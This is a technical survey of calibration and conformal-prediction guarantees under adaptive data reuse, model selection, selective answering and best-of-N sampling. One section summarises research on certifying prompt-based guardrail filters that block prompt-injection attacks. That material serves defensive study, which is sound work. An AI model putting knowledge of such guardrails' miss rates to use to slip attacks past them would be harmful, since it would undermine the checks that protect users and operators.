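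A stricter threshold protects against selection with much less excess coverage than replicable calibration. With 25,000 cases per calibration set, 20 redraws, a 10% target and δ = 10%, the developer can calibrate on each set at a confidence of 1 − δ/20, as for a list of 20 candidates. This raises coverage to only about 90.5%. In an image simulation of the same size, replicable calibration with ρ = 1% raised coverage to 96.3% and the average prediction set from 15 labels to 56. Replicable calibration is worth the larger prediction sets mainly when the parties need identical systems for another reason, such as comparing a deployed file with a certified one.

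### Repairing a prompt after seeing the results

Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration letters drafted with a prompt contain the wrong dose. The developer reads those 20, adds an instruction for each drug involved, tests the new prompt on the same 1,000, and finds no errors. For a prompt chosen in advance, that result would have a p-value of 0.004% at a 1% target. But the new prompt's true violation rate could still be close to 2%, because the added instructions may fix those 20 letters and hardly any others.

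Feedback can do harm even if the developer sees only overall figures, not individual cases. Suppose the developer wants to flag letters with a wrong dose, and half of the n calibration letters have one. The developer writes k filters, each no better than a coin flip, and asks for the accuracy of each. About half score above 50% by luck. The developer reverses the outputs of the others and lets all k filters vote. Each filter now beats 50% by about 0.4/√n on the calibration letters, and voting combines these small advantages. The measured accuracy of the vote exceeds 50% by about 0.32 · √(k/n) when k is well below n, but its true accuracy is still 50%.

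With 1,000 letters, a vote of 100 such filters appears to be 60% accurate, and a vote of 1,000 appears to be 79% accurate. The single luckiest filter would appear to be about 54% accurate if picked from a list of 100, and about 55% if picked from a list of 1,000.

The earlier bounds contain log K because they must hold for every candidate the developer might select. With a fixed list, K is the length of the list. With feedback, K must count every candidate that some sequence of answers could have produced. In the example, each of the k answers is either above or below 50%, so there are 2^k possible votes, and log(2^k) is about 0.69k. The error therefore grows like √(k/n) instead of √((log k)/n). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a similar example and concludes that the guarantee becomes empty once k reaches n. Its example resembles the common practice of combining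 models. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives the same two rates and describes the difference as an exponential loss in k.

The simplest remedy is to use a fresh calibration set after every repair. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total number of cases needed for T rounds as T · log(2T/δ)/(2ε²), if every measured loss must be within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. With 20 rounds, ε = 2 percentage points and δ = 10%, that is about 150,000 cases. A fixed list of 20 models would need only about 7,500.

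Reuse during ordinary development is often much less harmful than the worst case. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models generally scored lower on the new images, but there was little or no overfitting from repeated use, and newer models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. This evidence is less reassuring for a developer with a few hundred calibration cases and a 1% target, because the result then depends on a handful of failures. A developer who reads those failures also learns much more about the calibration set than a benchmark score would reveal.

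### The reusable holdout

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the formal study of this problem. It showed that ordinary averages can reliably answer only a number of adaptive questions proportional to the sample size n, and that other methods can answer exponentially more. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) then proposed a reusable holdout, a procedure that answers repeated questions about a protected data set while limiting what each answer reveals. The developer can study a separate training set freely but can access the protected set only through this procedure.

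1. The developer asks for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of letters in which a new prompt gets the dose wrong.
2. The program computes this average on both sets.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a tolerance, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the training average. The developer then learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the protected average plus fresh noise and deducts one from a budget.
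5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that replacing any one protected case would barely change the probability of any answer. The answers therefore reveal almost nothing specific to individual cases, so a prompt based on them should do about as well on new cases as on the protected ones. A question uses some of the budget only if the training average is misleading. The number of questions can grow exponentially with n as long as the number of misleading averages grows more slowly than n².

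In an experiment by Dwork and colleagues, the labels were random, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate. The data had 10,000 attributes, with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases. An analyst kept 500 attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and combined them into a classifier. Its estimated accuracy on an ordinary holdout was over 63%. The reusable holdout kept the estimate within 4 percentage points of the true accuracy, which was the tolerance.

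The proof requires far more data than this. With its constants, answering 100 questions to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence takes about 1.3 million protected cases, even with a budget of one. A 10-point margin would also be useless for a 1% target.

Dwork and colleagues also describe a version without noise for yes-or-no questions, which is well suited to certification. Its proof counts the possible sequences of answers. Suppose the hospital tests up to 20 successive versions of a prompt on the same protected letters, with a 1% target and 95% confidence, and tells the developer only whether each version passed. The developer may use the training letters in any way. If testing stops at the first pass, each version is the one the developer would write after all earlier versions failed, so only 20 versions are possible and the Bonferroni correction for a list of 20 applies. The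 table shows how many protected letters the hospital needs if a version must have no violations to pass.

| Rule for stopping | Versions that could arise | Letters needed |
|---|---|---|
| At the first pass | 20 | 597 |
| At the second pass | 210 | 831 |
| After 20 tests, whatever the results | 1,048,575 | 1,678 |
| A fresh set of letters for every test | 20 | 11,940 |

Withholding the failed letters and exact scores from the developer therefore saves most of the cost of fresh data, but the developer then has to learn from failures on the training letters.

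### Guess-and-Check

Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that the proven bounds for noisy answers often do worse than splitting the data. They proposed Guess-and-Check, in which the developer's wrong guesses are the main limit on reusing the data.

1. The developer uses an open data set to propose an estimate and a margin, for example a failure rate of 8% plus or minus 10 points.
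2. The program computes the failure rate on the protected set, with its own margin.
3. If the interval from the protected set lies entirely inside the proposed one, the program releases the proposal unchanged.
4. Otherwise it records a failed check and releases the protected rate, rounded to a grid that is as coarse as the proposed margin allows.
5. If the margin leaves no room for rounding, the program stops.

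The program divides the permitted error probability δ among all possible histories. With δ = 10%, the tenth question gets a share of 0.037% if every earlier check succeeded. If one check failed and the program released a rate from a grid of 50 values, the failure could have come at any of the nine earlier questions. That makes 450 possible histories, and the tenth question's share falls to 0.00002%. With 1,000 protected cases, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 9.0 percentage points instead of 6.6.

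In simulations with up to 40,000 questions, Guess-and-Check answered about 100 times as many questions as the best worst-case bounds allowed. It also outperformed sample splitting on data sets of 2,000 cases or more. In one run with 30,000 cases, only four checks failed. But only about 200 of the 40,000 questions depended on earlier answers, so a developer who adapts to every answer could exhaust Guess-and-Check much sooner.

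### Certifying a fixed pool or a chain of rewrites

A guardrail is a filter that decides whether to block what enters or leaves an AI system. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) studies guardrails that consist of a general language model with a system prompt. The model answers only "block" or "allow", with no score to threshold, so the developer can adjust only the prompt. The aim is to let through as many harmless inputs as possible while missing at most a share α of attacks.

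Their first procedure, CPS (certified prompt search), uses different data to write prompts and to test them. It generates 20 prompts by running an automatic prompt optimiser on each of 20 random samples from the training set. It then applies learn-then-test with a Bonferroni correction, using the exact binomial test on the attacks in a certification set. Among the certified prompts, it deploys the one that lets through the largest number of harmless inputs in that same set.

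CPS can only certify prompts already in the pool, and certification is hard when the certification set is small. One data set left 149 attacks for certification. With a 10% target and δ = 10%, a prompt could miss at most five of them (3.4%) and still be certified.

The second procedure, CRISP (constrained risk-calibrated iterative system-prompt optimization), uses the certification results to guide further prompt writing. It starts from one prompt and runs for 20 rounds.

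1. Sort the prompts so far into certified and uncertified.
2. Take the certified prompt that lets through the most harmless training inputs, and have a language model rewrite it to allow some that it wrongly blocks.
3. Take the uncertified prompt that misses the fewest training attacks, and have the language model rewrite it to block some of those it misses.
4. Send each new prompt to Guess-and-Check, which returns an upper limit on its miss rate. Certify the prompt if the limit is at most α.
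5. After the last round, deploy the certified prompt that lets through the most harmless inputs in the certification set.

The rewriting model receives examples only from the training set. Guess-and-Check first computes an upper limit from the training attacks and rejects the prompt if that limit is above α, without using the certification attacks. Otherwise, it computes a second limit from the certification attacks. If the training limit is higher, Guess-and-Check releases the training limit, and the search receives only the fact that the check succeeded. If not, it releases a rounded figure and records a failed check. The search never uses the harmless certification inputs, so the developer can compare the certified prompts on fresh data in the last step.

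In tests on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the input, CRISP certified a prompt in all twelve settings and CPS did so in eight. The CRISP guarantee covers one run, and Jawad and colleagues ran CRISP separately for each target, with the full error allowance δ each time. A developer who ran CRISP for three targets on one certification set and then picked a result would have to allow for an error probability of up to 3δ.

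### Checking a growing calibration set

If the hospital labels more visits every week, recalibrates on all of them, and deploys the system once the shortlists are short enough, it is more likely to stop in a week when the threshold is too low by chance. The high-probability guarantee limits this risk for one fixed number of cases but gives no protection over an unlimited number of weeks. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a running average repeatedly strays from its mean by nearly √(2 log log n) standard deviations, which eventually exceeds any fixed safety margin measured in standard deviations.

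Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule under which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the deployed risk is at most α at every n. The hospital can then stop at any time and for any reason. As in conformal risk control, the rule picks the least conservative setting whose average calibration loss is low enough, here at most α − γₙ. For an error rate with a target of at most 50%, the margin is

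γₙ = 1.44 · √(α(1 − α) · h/n), with h = 2 · log(1 + log₂(n/m)) + log(π²/(6δ)).

m is the smallest n at which the margin is at most α. When n is below m, the method lists every code. With δ = 10%, m is 53 for a 10% target and 575 for a 1% target.

Let λ₀ be the least conservative setting whose true risk is at most α, and suppose that its risk is exactly α. Because the loss is monotone, the rule can choose a less conservative setting only if the average calibration loss at λ₀ is at most α − γₙ. It is therefore enough to bound how far this one running average can fall below its mean. Ville's inequality gives such a bound for a limited range of n, so the proof divides the possible values of n into ranges that double in length and gives each range a share of δ.

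The table shows where the threshold lies among the calibration scores for a 10% target and δ = 10%.

| Calibration cases | Average guarantee | High-probability guarantee at this n | High-probability guarantee at every n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91st smallest | 95th | 99th |
| 1,000 | 901st | 913th | 934th |
| 10,000 | 9,001st | 9,039th | 9,116th |

Hultberg and colleagues also prove that no margin of this kind can shrink faster than √(log log n/n) and still keep the risk below α at every n. If the hospital doesn't need a system until it has, say, 1,000 visits, it can set m to 1,000 in advance and get a smaller margin from then on.

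The guarantee still holds if the developer checks the results repeatedly, but only while the score function stays fixed. If the developer rewrites the prompt after 1,000 visits, the new prompt needs its own share of δ and a new count starting with the next visit.

### Sharing one set among the steps of a pipeline

A pipeline may have several steps that all have to succeed on the same case. For example, a hospital's system may first shortlist diagnoses and then billing codes, and the second list is useful only if the first contains the right diagnosis. If the first step succeeds on 90% of visits, and the second succeeds on 90% of those visits, both succeed on 81%. To calibrate the second step, the hospital needs visits on which the first succeeded. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines when these visits can come from the set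 already used to calibrate the first step.

Sharing calibration data between two steps can fail even if both score functions are fixed in advance. In one counterexample, each case is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are 40 calibration cases. Each step should succeed half the time, so the target for passing both is 25%. The first step accepts numbers up to the 21st smallest calibration number, which leaves 21 calibration cases for the second step. The second step accepts high numbers, with a threshold that keeps the 11 highest of these 21. A new number therefore passes both steps if it falls between the 11th and 21st smallest calibration numbers. The 40 calibration numbers create 41 gaps, and a new number is equally likely to fall into any of them. Ten of the gaps lie in this range, so the coverage is 10/41, or 24.39%, which is below the target. A simulation gave 24.37%.

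This happens because the calibration case that set the first threshold always survives the first step, whereas a new case might not. If the hospital drops that calibration case, 20 cases remain, the second threshold moves to the 10th smallest number, and coverage rises to 11/41, or 26.8%. Yang and colleagues prove that with fixed score functions and no ties, dropping the threshold case at each step always restores the average guarantee, provided the ranks are computed as in this example. Keeping the threshold case causes an error that can go in either direction but is of order 1/n, so it matters little in large samples.

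Refitting the second step's score function using the first step's calibration results is more dangerous, because the new function may give the reused cases unusually low scores. In the worst case, every reused case scores below the threshold and provides no information about new ones. With u reused survivors, f fresh ones and a threshold at rank r, worst-case coverage is (r − u)/(f + 1), or zero if r is below u. For example, with 50 reused survivors, 50 fresh ones and a 90% target, the usual rank is 91 and coverage could be as low as 41/51, or about 80%. If all the survivors are reused, only a threshold that accepts everything is safe in general.

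Using a fresh part of the calibration data for each step restores the guarantee. The earlier thresholds and the current score function are fixed before the developer uses a new part, so the surviving cases in that part are exchangeable with a new case that survives. Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated three-step supply chain, with 1,000 calibration cases and a target coverage of 81.8% for all three steps together. Coverage averaged 82.0%, but fell 4.7 percentage points short of the target when they calibrated each step on all the cases, regardless of which had survived.

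The hospital can also divide the permitted failures among the steps, for example 10% of all visits for the first and 9% for the second. Every step can then use the whole calibration set if each step's score function is fixed in advance. The failure rates add up to at most 19%, however the failures are related. This saves data but tends to be conservative, because a visit that fails at both steps counts twice. In the supply-chain test, coverage after two steps was 89.8%, above the required 86.4%, and the refitted system with fresh data cost 5.5% less to run.

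Fresh parts of the calibration data become too small when there are many steps. With ten steps and 300 calibration cases in total, at least one step had no finite threshold in about two-thirds of the runs. As a compromise for such pipelines, Yang and colleagues suggest that consecutive steps share one part as long as their score functions stay fixed, and that the developer use a new part only after refitting.

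## Guarantees for the cases a system selects

Suppose the hospital fixes its score function in advance and calibrates on fresh visits, so that the average guarantee holds. It then bills a visit automatically if the shortlist contains a single code, and sends every other visit to a clerk. The guarantee limits the average error rate over all visits, but not the rate among those billed automatically. If 100 of 1,000 shortlists omit the correct code, and the system bills 100 visits automatically, they may be the same 100 visits. Every automatic bill would then be wrong, although the overall error rate is still 10%. If a system acts on a share s of cases, the error rate among them can be as high as α/s.

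Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, came close to this worst case with a set of molecules of which only 3% were active against an HIV target. At 90% coverage, their conformal predictor achieved the required coverage overall, but about 80% of the molecules it labelled only "active" were inactive. At 99% coverage, more than 35% were still inactive. Every other prediction set contained both labels and could not be wrong, so all the errors were among the molecules that a chemist would test next.

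### Comparing a selected case with its peers

Coverage conditional on selection is the probability that a prediction set contains the truth, given that the system selected the case. According to the review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), statisticians have studied the same problem for estimates of model parameters since at least 1973. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) shows how to keep this coverage at or above 1 − α for conformal prediction sets.

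The ordinary rank proof fails for a selected case because that case has passed a test that many calibration cases would have failed. Jin and Ren therefore compare the selected case only with calibration cases that would have passed in its place.

1. Swap the selected case with one calibration case and run the selection rule again.
2. If the rule selects the calibration case in its new position, add that case to the reference set.
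3. Repeat this for every calibration case. With r cases in the reference set, use their ⌈(1 − α)(r + 1)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold.

For example, the hospital predicts how many minutes each visit will last and reserves a larger room for the two longest of tomorrow's five visits. The target is 20%, and there are nine calibration visits:

| Predicted minutes | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 60 |
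|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in minutes | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 14 | 11 |

The ordinary threshold is the eighth smallest error, 11 minutes. Tomorrow's predictions are 12, 22, 35, 48 and 55 minutes, and the hospital selects the last two. A calibration visit could replace either one only if its prediction were above 35 minutes. Four visits qualify, with errors of 9, 6, 14 and 11 minutes, and the threshold becomes the largest error, 14. The intervals are then 34 to 62 minutes and 41 to 69 minutes. If the hospital had selected the two visits with the shortest predictions, the reference set would have been the first five calibration visits and the threshold would have been 5 minutes, so the repair can also shorten intervals.

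The proof requires a fixed score function and a selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases. Given that the rule selected the new case, each of the r reference cases was equally likely to be in the new case's position, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the r + 1 scores. Like the ordinary guarantee, this one holds on average over calibration sets.

Calibrating only on selected cases leaves a smaller sample. A 1% target requires at least 99 reference cases for a finite threshold, so a system that acts on one visit in 100 needs nearly 10,000 calibration visits.

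The hospital's billing rule is harder than the room rule because it depends on the calibration labels through the threshold. The swap puts the new visit among the calibration cases, so the user has to try each possible code as the visit's label, as in full conformal prediction. The recomputed shortlist may also contain several codes. If the hospital then bills only the visits that still have a single code, it makes a further selection that the guarantee does not cover.

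### Conformal selection

A hospital can use conformal selection, which Jin and Candès developed, to choose which visits to bill automatically. The method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong selections, applied here to cases instead of prompts. This limit suits a hospital that acts on every selection.

Suppose the model proposes one code per visit, with a confidence score. The hospital has n calibration visits, m new visits and a target q for the share of selected codes that are wrong.

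1. For each new visit, count the calibration visits on which the model was wrong but more confident than on the new one. Add one and divide by n + 1. The result is the visit's conformal p-value.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m, and pick the k visits with the smallest p-values. If there is no such k, pick none.

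The last two steps are the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for controlling the false discovery rate. Suppose there are 99 calibration visits, ten new ones and a 10% target, and the p-values are 1%, 1%, 4%, 4%, 4%, 8%, 10%, 13%, 16% and 21%. The cut-offs rise from 1% to 10% in steps of one point. The fifth p-value is below its cut-off of 5%, and all later ones are above theirs, so the hospital picks the first five visits. These include the third, even though its p-value of 4% is above its cut-off of 3%, because the procedure picks every visit up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its cut-off.

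The p-value estimates the share of all visits that are wrong and have at least this much confidence. A p-value of 4% gives an estimate of 0.4 wrong visits among the ten, which is 8% of the five picks. The procedure goes as far down the list as it can while the estimated share of wrong picks stays at or below q.

These p-values have a weaker property than those in learn-then-test. The chance that a visit is both wrong and has a p-value of u or less is at most u, but among wrong visits alone, the chance of such a p-value can be higher. Jin and Candès prove that the false discovery rate is still at most q if the calibration and new cases are independent draws from one source. The score function, and any cut-off that defines a good outcome, must not depend on the calibration data. The calibration labels must also be correct. Yu, Wei and Jing (2026) show in *Robust Conformalized Selection with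 Noisy Responses* that label mistakes can push the false discovery rate above its target, for instance if the coders who check the calibration visits accept wrong codes as correct. Random mistakes more often make the method pick too few cases.

The size of the batch matters too, because a batch with no picks counts as having an error share of zero. If the hospital runs the procedure on one visit at a time, the guarantee limits only the probability that a visit is both picked and wrong. With a 10% target, every pick could still be wrong. Jin and Ren make the same point about the false coverage rate, the expected share of selected cases whose prediction sets miss the truth.

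Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, argues that conformal selection needs many calibration errors, which accurate models do not produce. Balaji calculates the p-value with a denominator of the number of wrong calibration cases plus one, instead of n + 1. With 25 errors among 154 calibration cases and a 10% target, that version must select at least 38.5% of the new cases or none, while the version above has a minimum of only 6.5%. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the stricter formula.

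### Keeping the best of several answers

Many systems sample several answers from a language model and keep the one that a verifier, a second model that grades answers, scores highest. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) defines this as best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of independent answers to each question. The kept answer has a different distribution from a single sampled answer. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) shows that best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability density by N·F^(N − 1), where F is the share of answers to the same question that score no higher. With N = 32, the factor is about 23 for an answer at the 99th percentile and practically zero for one at the median.

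A threshold calibrated on one answer per question can fail when the system samples several answers and accepts one that passes. Suppose 90% of questions are easy, and every answer to them is right and passes the verifier's threshold half the time. On the other 10%, every answer is wrong and passes 5% of the time. With one answer per question, 1.1% of accepted answers are wrong. With 32 answers per question, at least one passes on almost every easy question and on 81% of the hard ones. As a result, 8.2% of accepted answers are wrong. Fresh calibration data with only one answer per question would not reveal this increase.

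The remedy is to treat calibration questions exactly like new ones. The developer samples N answers to each, keeps the highest-scoring one, and labels only that one. This relies on the results being exchangeable. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) proves that they are if the questions are exchangeable and one fixed procedure, which may be random, generates and scores the answers to every question. The remedy needs no extra labels, but it takes N times as much sampling, and the developer has to recalibrate after changing N or the verifier.

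This makes the calibration answers comparable with the deployed ones, but the system still acts only on answers above the threshold. The developer therefore also needs a guarantee on the error rate among accepted answers. Balaji combines this guarantee with the correction, and the resulting procedure often accepts almost no answers.

### A stability correction for selective answering

In selective answering, a language model answers a question only if its uncertainty is at or below a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The aim is an error rate of at most α among the questions it answers. If each wrong answer scores 1 − α, each right answer −α and each abstention 0, the error rate among answered questions is at most α exactly when the expected score is zero or less.

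This loss is not monotone, because a higher threshold lets in right answers as well as wrong ones. An earlier method, linear expectation constraints, chose the largest threshold at which the calibration counts added up to −1 or less. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where this method fails. Uncertainty is uniform between 0 and 1, and the model is wrong when uncertainty is between 0.1 and 0.2 or above 0.6. With 25 calibration questions and a 20% target, the error rate among answered questions is 20.8%. The method checks many thresholds and takes the largest that seems acceptable, but that threshold may seem acceptable only by luck.

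Their correction limits the search.

1. On separate data, certify an anchor, a threshold whose expected count is at most −η. The margin η is the share of questions answered at the anchor times the gap between α and the error rate there.
2. From η and n, compute how many calibration questions beyond the anchor the search may include. Call this number h.
3. On the final calibration set, examine the anchor and the next h uncertainty values. Deploy the largest threshold at which the counts add up to zero or less, or abstain on everything if there is none.

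A new question has a chance of at most h/(n + 1) of being among those added beyond the anchor, and it then contributes at most 1 − α. Apart from a small allowance for calibration sets on which the anchor itself looks bad, it is enough that

(1 − α) · h ≤ (n + 1) · η.

Suppose the anchor answers half of all questions with a 4% error rate, and the target is 20%. Then η is 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.08, and 1,000 calibration questions allow h = 100. The system can then answer about 60% of questions instead of 50%. Even if all the added answers were wrong, 12 of every 60 answers would be wrong, which equals the 20% target.

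Wang and colleagues also give a version based on Angelopoulos's stability argument. It requires the calibration counts to add up to −c or less, where c is a buffer fixed in advance to cover the effect that one question can have on the choice. In the example, this version allows only about 50 additional questions.

Both versions give an average guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data used to certify the anchor, the error rate among answered questions, pooled over all possible final calibration sets, is at most α. The single threshold the hospital deploys may still have a higher error rate. Unlike the false discovery rate, this pooled rate does not improve when the system abstains, because abstentions add neither errors nor answers.

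Learn-then-test, applied to the calibration questions answered at each threshold, gives a guarantee for the specific threshold deployed. With 20 thresholds, a Bonferroni correction, a 20% error target and δ = 5%, a threshold can pass only if the model answers at least 27 calibration questions, and if it answers exactly 27, all must be correct. This guarantee is more relevant for a hospital that calibrates once, and in Wang and colleagues' own tests, learn-then-test also usually let the system answer more questions.

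Learn-then-test also has a selection problem, because a hospital acts only on the certificates it receives. Balaji points out that if a procedure issues a certificate on a share P of calibration sets, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as δ/P. If δ = 10% and the procedure issues certificates on 5% of calibration sets, every issued certificate could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

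### When a tuned score also selects the cases

All these repairs assume a fixed score function. If the developer tuned it on the calibration data and the system also uses it to decide when to act, the reference cases no longer represent the selected ones. In an extreme case, the confidence score is fitted so closely to the calibration data that it ranks every calibration visit the model got wrong below every new visit. Every new visit then gets the smallest possible p-value, because no wrong calibration visit has a higher confidence. Conformal selection picks all the new visits whatever the target, so if the model is wrong on 40% of them, 40% of the picks are wrong.

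Milder tuning raises the error rate more when the system selects cases, because the relevant sample size is then the number of reference cases. In the earlier example, choosing among 20 equally good score functions with 1,000 calibration visits raised the error rate from 10% to 11.8%. If the system acts on a tenth of visits, each function has only about 100 reference cases, and the error rate among selected visits rises to about 16%.

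Sample splitting solves both problems, as long as the developer finishes tuning before using the calibrating part to build the reference set. But if half of the 1,000 visits go to tuning and the system acts on a tenth of cases, only about 50 reference cases remain. For conformal selection, *Optimized Conformal Selection* (2024) gives conditions under which a developer can control the false discovery rate without splitting, even after choosing among several score functions or training one on all the labelled data.

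The capped random choice of Hegazy and colleagues also works if the system acts on a group of cases defined in advance by their inputs, but each candidate must then meet the stricter target within that group. The method does not help when each score function would select different cases.

If the list of score functions is final, learn-then-test can treat each combination of score function and threshold as a separate system. With 20 functions and 20 thresholds each, there are 400 systems to test. At the same 20% target and δ = 5%, the minimum number of error-free answers rises only from 27 to 41.

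## Measured error rates after choosing models and scores

The bounds limit how far selection can lower coverage, and experiments measure the actual drop for particular models and data. A single system's error rate is little evidence of the effect of selection, so researchers repeat the whole procedure many times and average the coverage. All experiments in this section targeted 90% coverage.

### Ridge regressions on random features

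Liang and colleagues simulated a regression problem with 300 input features. They built each candidate by picking 30 features at random and fitting a ridge regression, a linear model that penalizes large coefficients, to 300 training cases. They calibrated every candidate on the same n cases, kept the one with the narrowest intervals, and checked whether its interval for a new case contained the true value. With 5,000 trials per setting, the standard error of each coverage figure is about half a percentage point.

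In the sparse version of the problem, only 15 of the 300 features affect the outcome. In the dense version, all 300 do, equally. With 100 calibration cases and no correction for selection, coverage was as follows:

| Candidates | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.9% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 85.9% | 85.0% |
| 100 | 84.9% | 84.5% |
| 200 | 86.5% | 82.9% |
| 400 | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 800 | 82.8% | 81.8% |
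| 1,600 | 83.7% | 81.5% |

In the dense version, the first 50 candidates account for about five points of the loss and the next 1,550 for another three and a half, as expected if the loss grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

The dense candidates are nearly tied, because any 30 features carry about as much information as any other 30. The sparse candidates differ more, because a random set of 30 features contains one or two useful ones on average, and occasionally five or six. When a list includes a clear winner, the choice rarely depends on luck. This probably explains why selecting from 200 sparse candidates reduced coverage less than selecting from 100. The widths fit this explanation. A selected model can beat the best single model's average width only by luck, and the selected intervals were 7% narrower than that model's with 200 candidates and 8.5% narrower with 100.

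Liang and colleagues then kept the number of candidates at 200 and varied the calibration set:

| Calibration cases | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81.1% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 85.5% | 82.3% |
| 200 | 86.7% | 85.1% |
| 300 | 87.8% | 86.6% |
| 400 | 89.7% | 87.2% |
| 500 | 88.9% | 87.5% |
| 600 | 89.8% | 87.9% |

In the dense version, the loss fell from 10 points at n = 50 to 2.1 points at n = 600. A loss proportional to 1/√n would have fallen only to 2.9 points. The loss probably fell faster because there are small real differences between the candidates, which a larger calibration set can detect. In the sparse version, the loss had almost vanished at 400 cases. The selected intervals there were only 0.4% narrower than the best single model's, so one candidate must have been selected nearly every time.

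Two further versions, one with heavy-tailed noise and one with heavy-tailed features, gave similar losses of coverage. A score that divides each error by its predicted size did too. Its lowest coverage was 78.3%, with heavy-tailed features, 200 candidates and 50 calibration cases.

Sample splitting and ModSel-CP, which repeats the model choice with the new case included, both kept coverage at about 90% or above. With 200 sparse candidate models and 100 cases, ModSel-CP's intervals were 6–7% wider than the best single model's, and splitting's were 11–12% wider. With 50 cases, they were 7% and 19% wider. Splitting then leaves only 25 cases for calibration, so the threshold is the 24th smallest score, which gives 92.3% coverage instead of 90%. By 600 cases, both methods' interval widths were within 2% of the best single model's.

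### Candidates that resemble one another

Ridge models on random features are unusually varied. In a ten-class classification test, Liang and colleagues instead chose among 14 to 38 random forests that differed only in the number of trees and the rule for splitting branches. With 150 calibration cases, uncorrected coverage was 88.2% to 89.4%. Independent, equally good candidates would have lost four to six points of coverage. The forests had the same training data and nearly the same design, so they presumably failed on many of the same cases.

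The test on real data used measurements of 45,730 protein structures. Liang and colleagues trained 40 random forests to predict quantiles and combined each with ten choices of quantile, giving 400 candidates. They drew 500 calibration cases and 100 test cases in each of 100 repetitions.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected selection | 88.1% | 13.56 |
| ModSel-CP | 89.9% | 14.18 |
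| Leave-one-out ModSel-CP | 89.9% | 14.14 |
| Sample splitting | 90.2% | 14.44 |
| Target lowered by the uniform bound | 99.2% | 19.76 |

The standard error of the uncorrected figure is 0.4 points, so the loss is probably real but could be anywhere from one to three points. ModSel-CP corrected it with intervals only 4.6% wider than the uncorrected ones, and splitting added another 1.8%. Lowering the target by the bound made the intervals 39% wider than ModSel-CP's and cut the error rate to 0.8%, although the user had asked for 10%. A developer who knew only that last method might reasonably conclude that the guarantee requires intervals that are too wide.

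All 100 repetitions used the same trained forests, so the result applies to one list of candidates. A different training sample of 300 proteins could have produced more closely matched candidates or a clearer winner.

### Tuning image classifiers

Zeng and colleagues studied the case where developers adjust an existing classifier instead of choosing one from a list. They used ResNet-18, a standard neural network for images, on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). For each tuning method, they compared tuning and calibrating on the same images with tuning and calibrating on separate images. The tuning bias is the coverage gap with the same images minus the coverage gap with separate images.

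The score for most of these tests adds up the predicted probabilities of all the classes that the model ranks above a given label, plus a random share of the label's own probability. Every tuning method changes those probabilities, but the methods differ in how freely they can do so:

- Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, and vector scaling adjusts a multiplier and an offset for each class, which makes 200 parameters for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. Both choose the values that make the observed labels as probable as possible.
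- Conformal training, in the version tested here, adds a layer of weights to the finished network. It adjusts them to reduce classification errors and the approximate size of the prediction sets. A layer that connects every class's output to every other's has about 10,000 weights for CIFAR-100 and a million for ImageNet.
- The constrained version of conformal training may change the probabilities but not the order in which the network ranks the classes for an image.

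| Tuning method | CIFAR-100, n = 2,500 | ImageNet, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.14 points | 0.04 points |
| Vector scaling | 1.13 points | 6.63 points |
| Conformal training of a layer | 5.5 points | 21.3 points |
| The same with the order constraint | 0.04 points | 0.02 points |

Zeng and colleagues define the coverage gap as an absolute difference, so a small bias could come from too much coverage. The largest bias, 21.3 points, must come from too little, because coverage can exceed a 90% target by at most 10 points. Since tuning on separate images keeps coverage close to the target, a bias of this size means the system failed on roughly 31% of new images.

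With 5,000 ImageNet images, vector scaling fits two numbers per class from about five images. If those five happen to be easy or untypical, the fitted offset raises the probabilities of their correct labels. It helps new images of that class less, so their scores are higher than the calibration scores and the threshold is too low. CIFAR-100 has 25 calibration images per class, which makes this less likely. A single temperature is fitted to all the images at once, so it can hardly adapt to any one of them.

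Chance alone could produce the temperature-scaling figures. Zeng and colleagues used 30 repetitions to study how the bias grows, and with that many, average coverage at these sample sizes would still vary by about a tenth of a percentage point.

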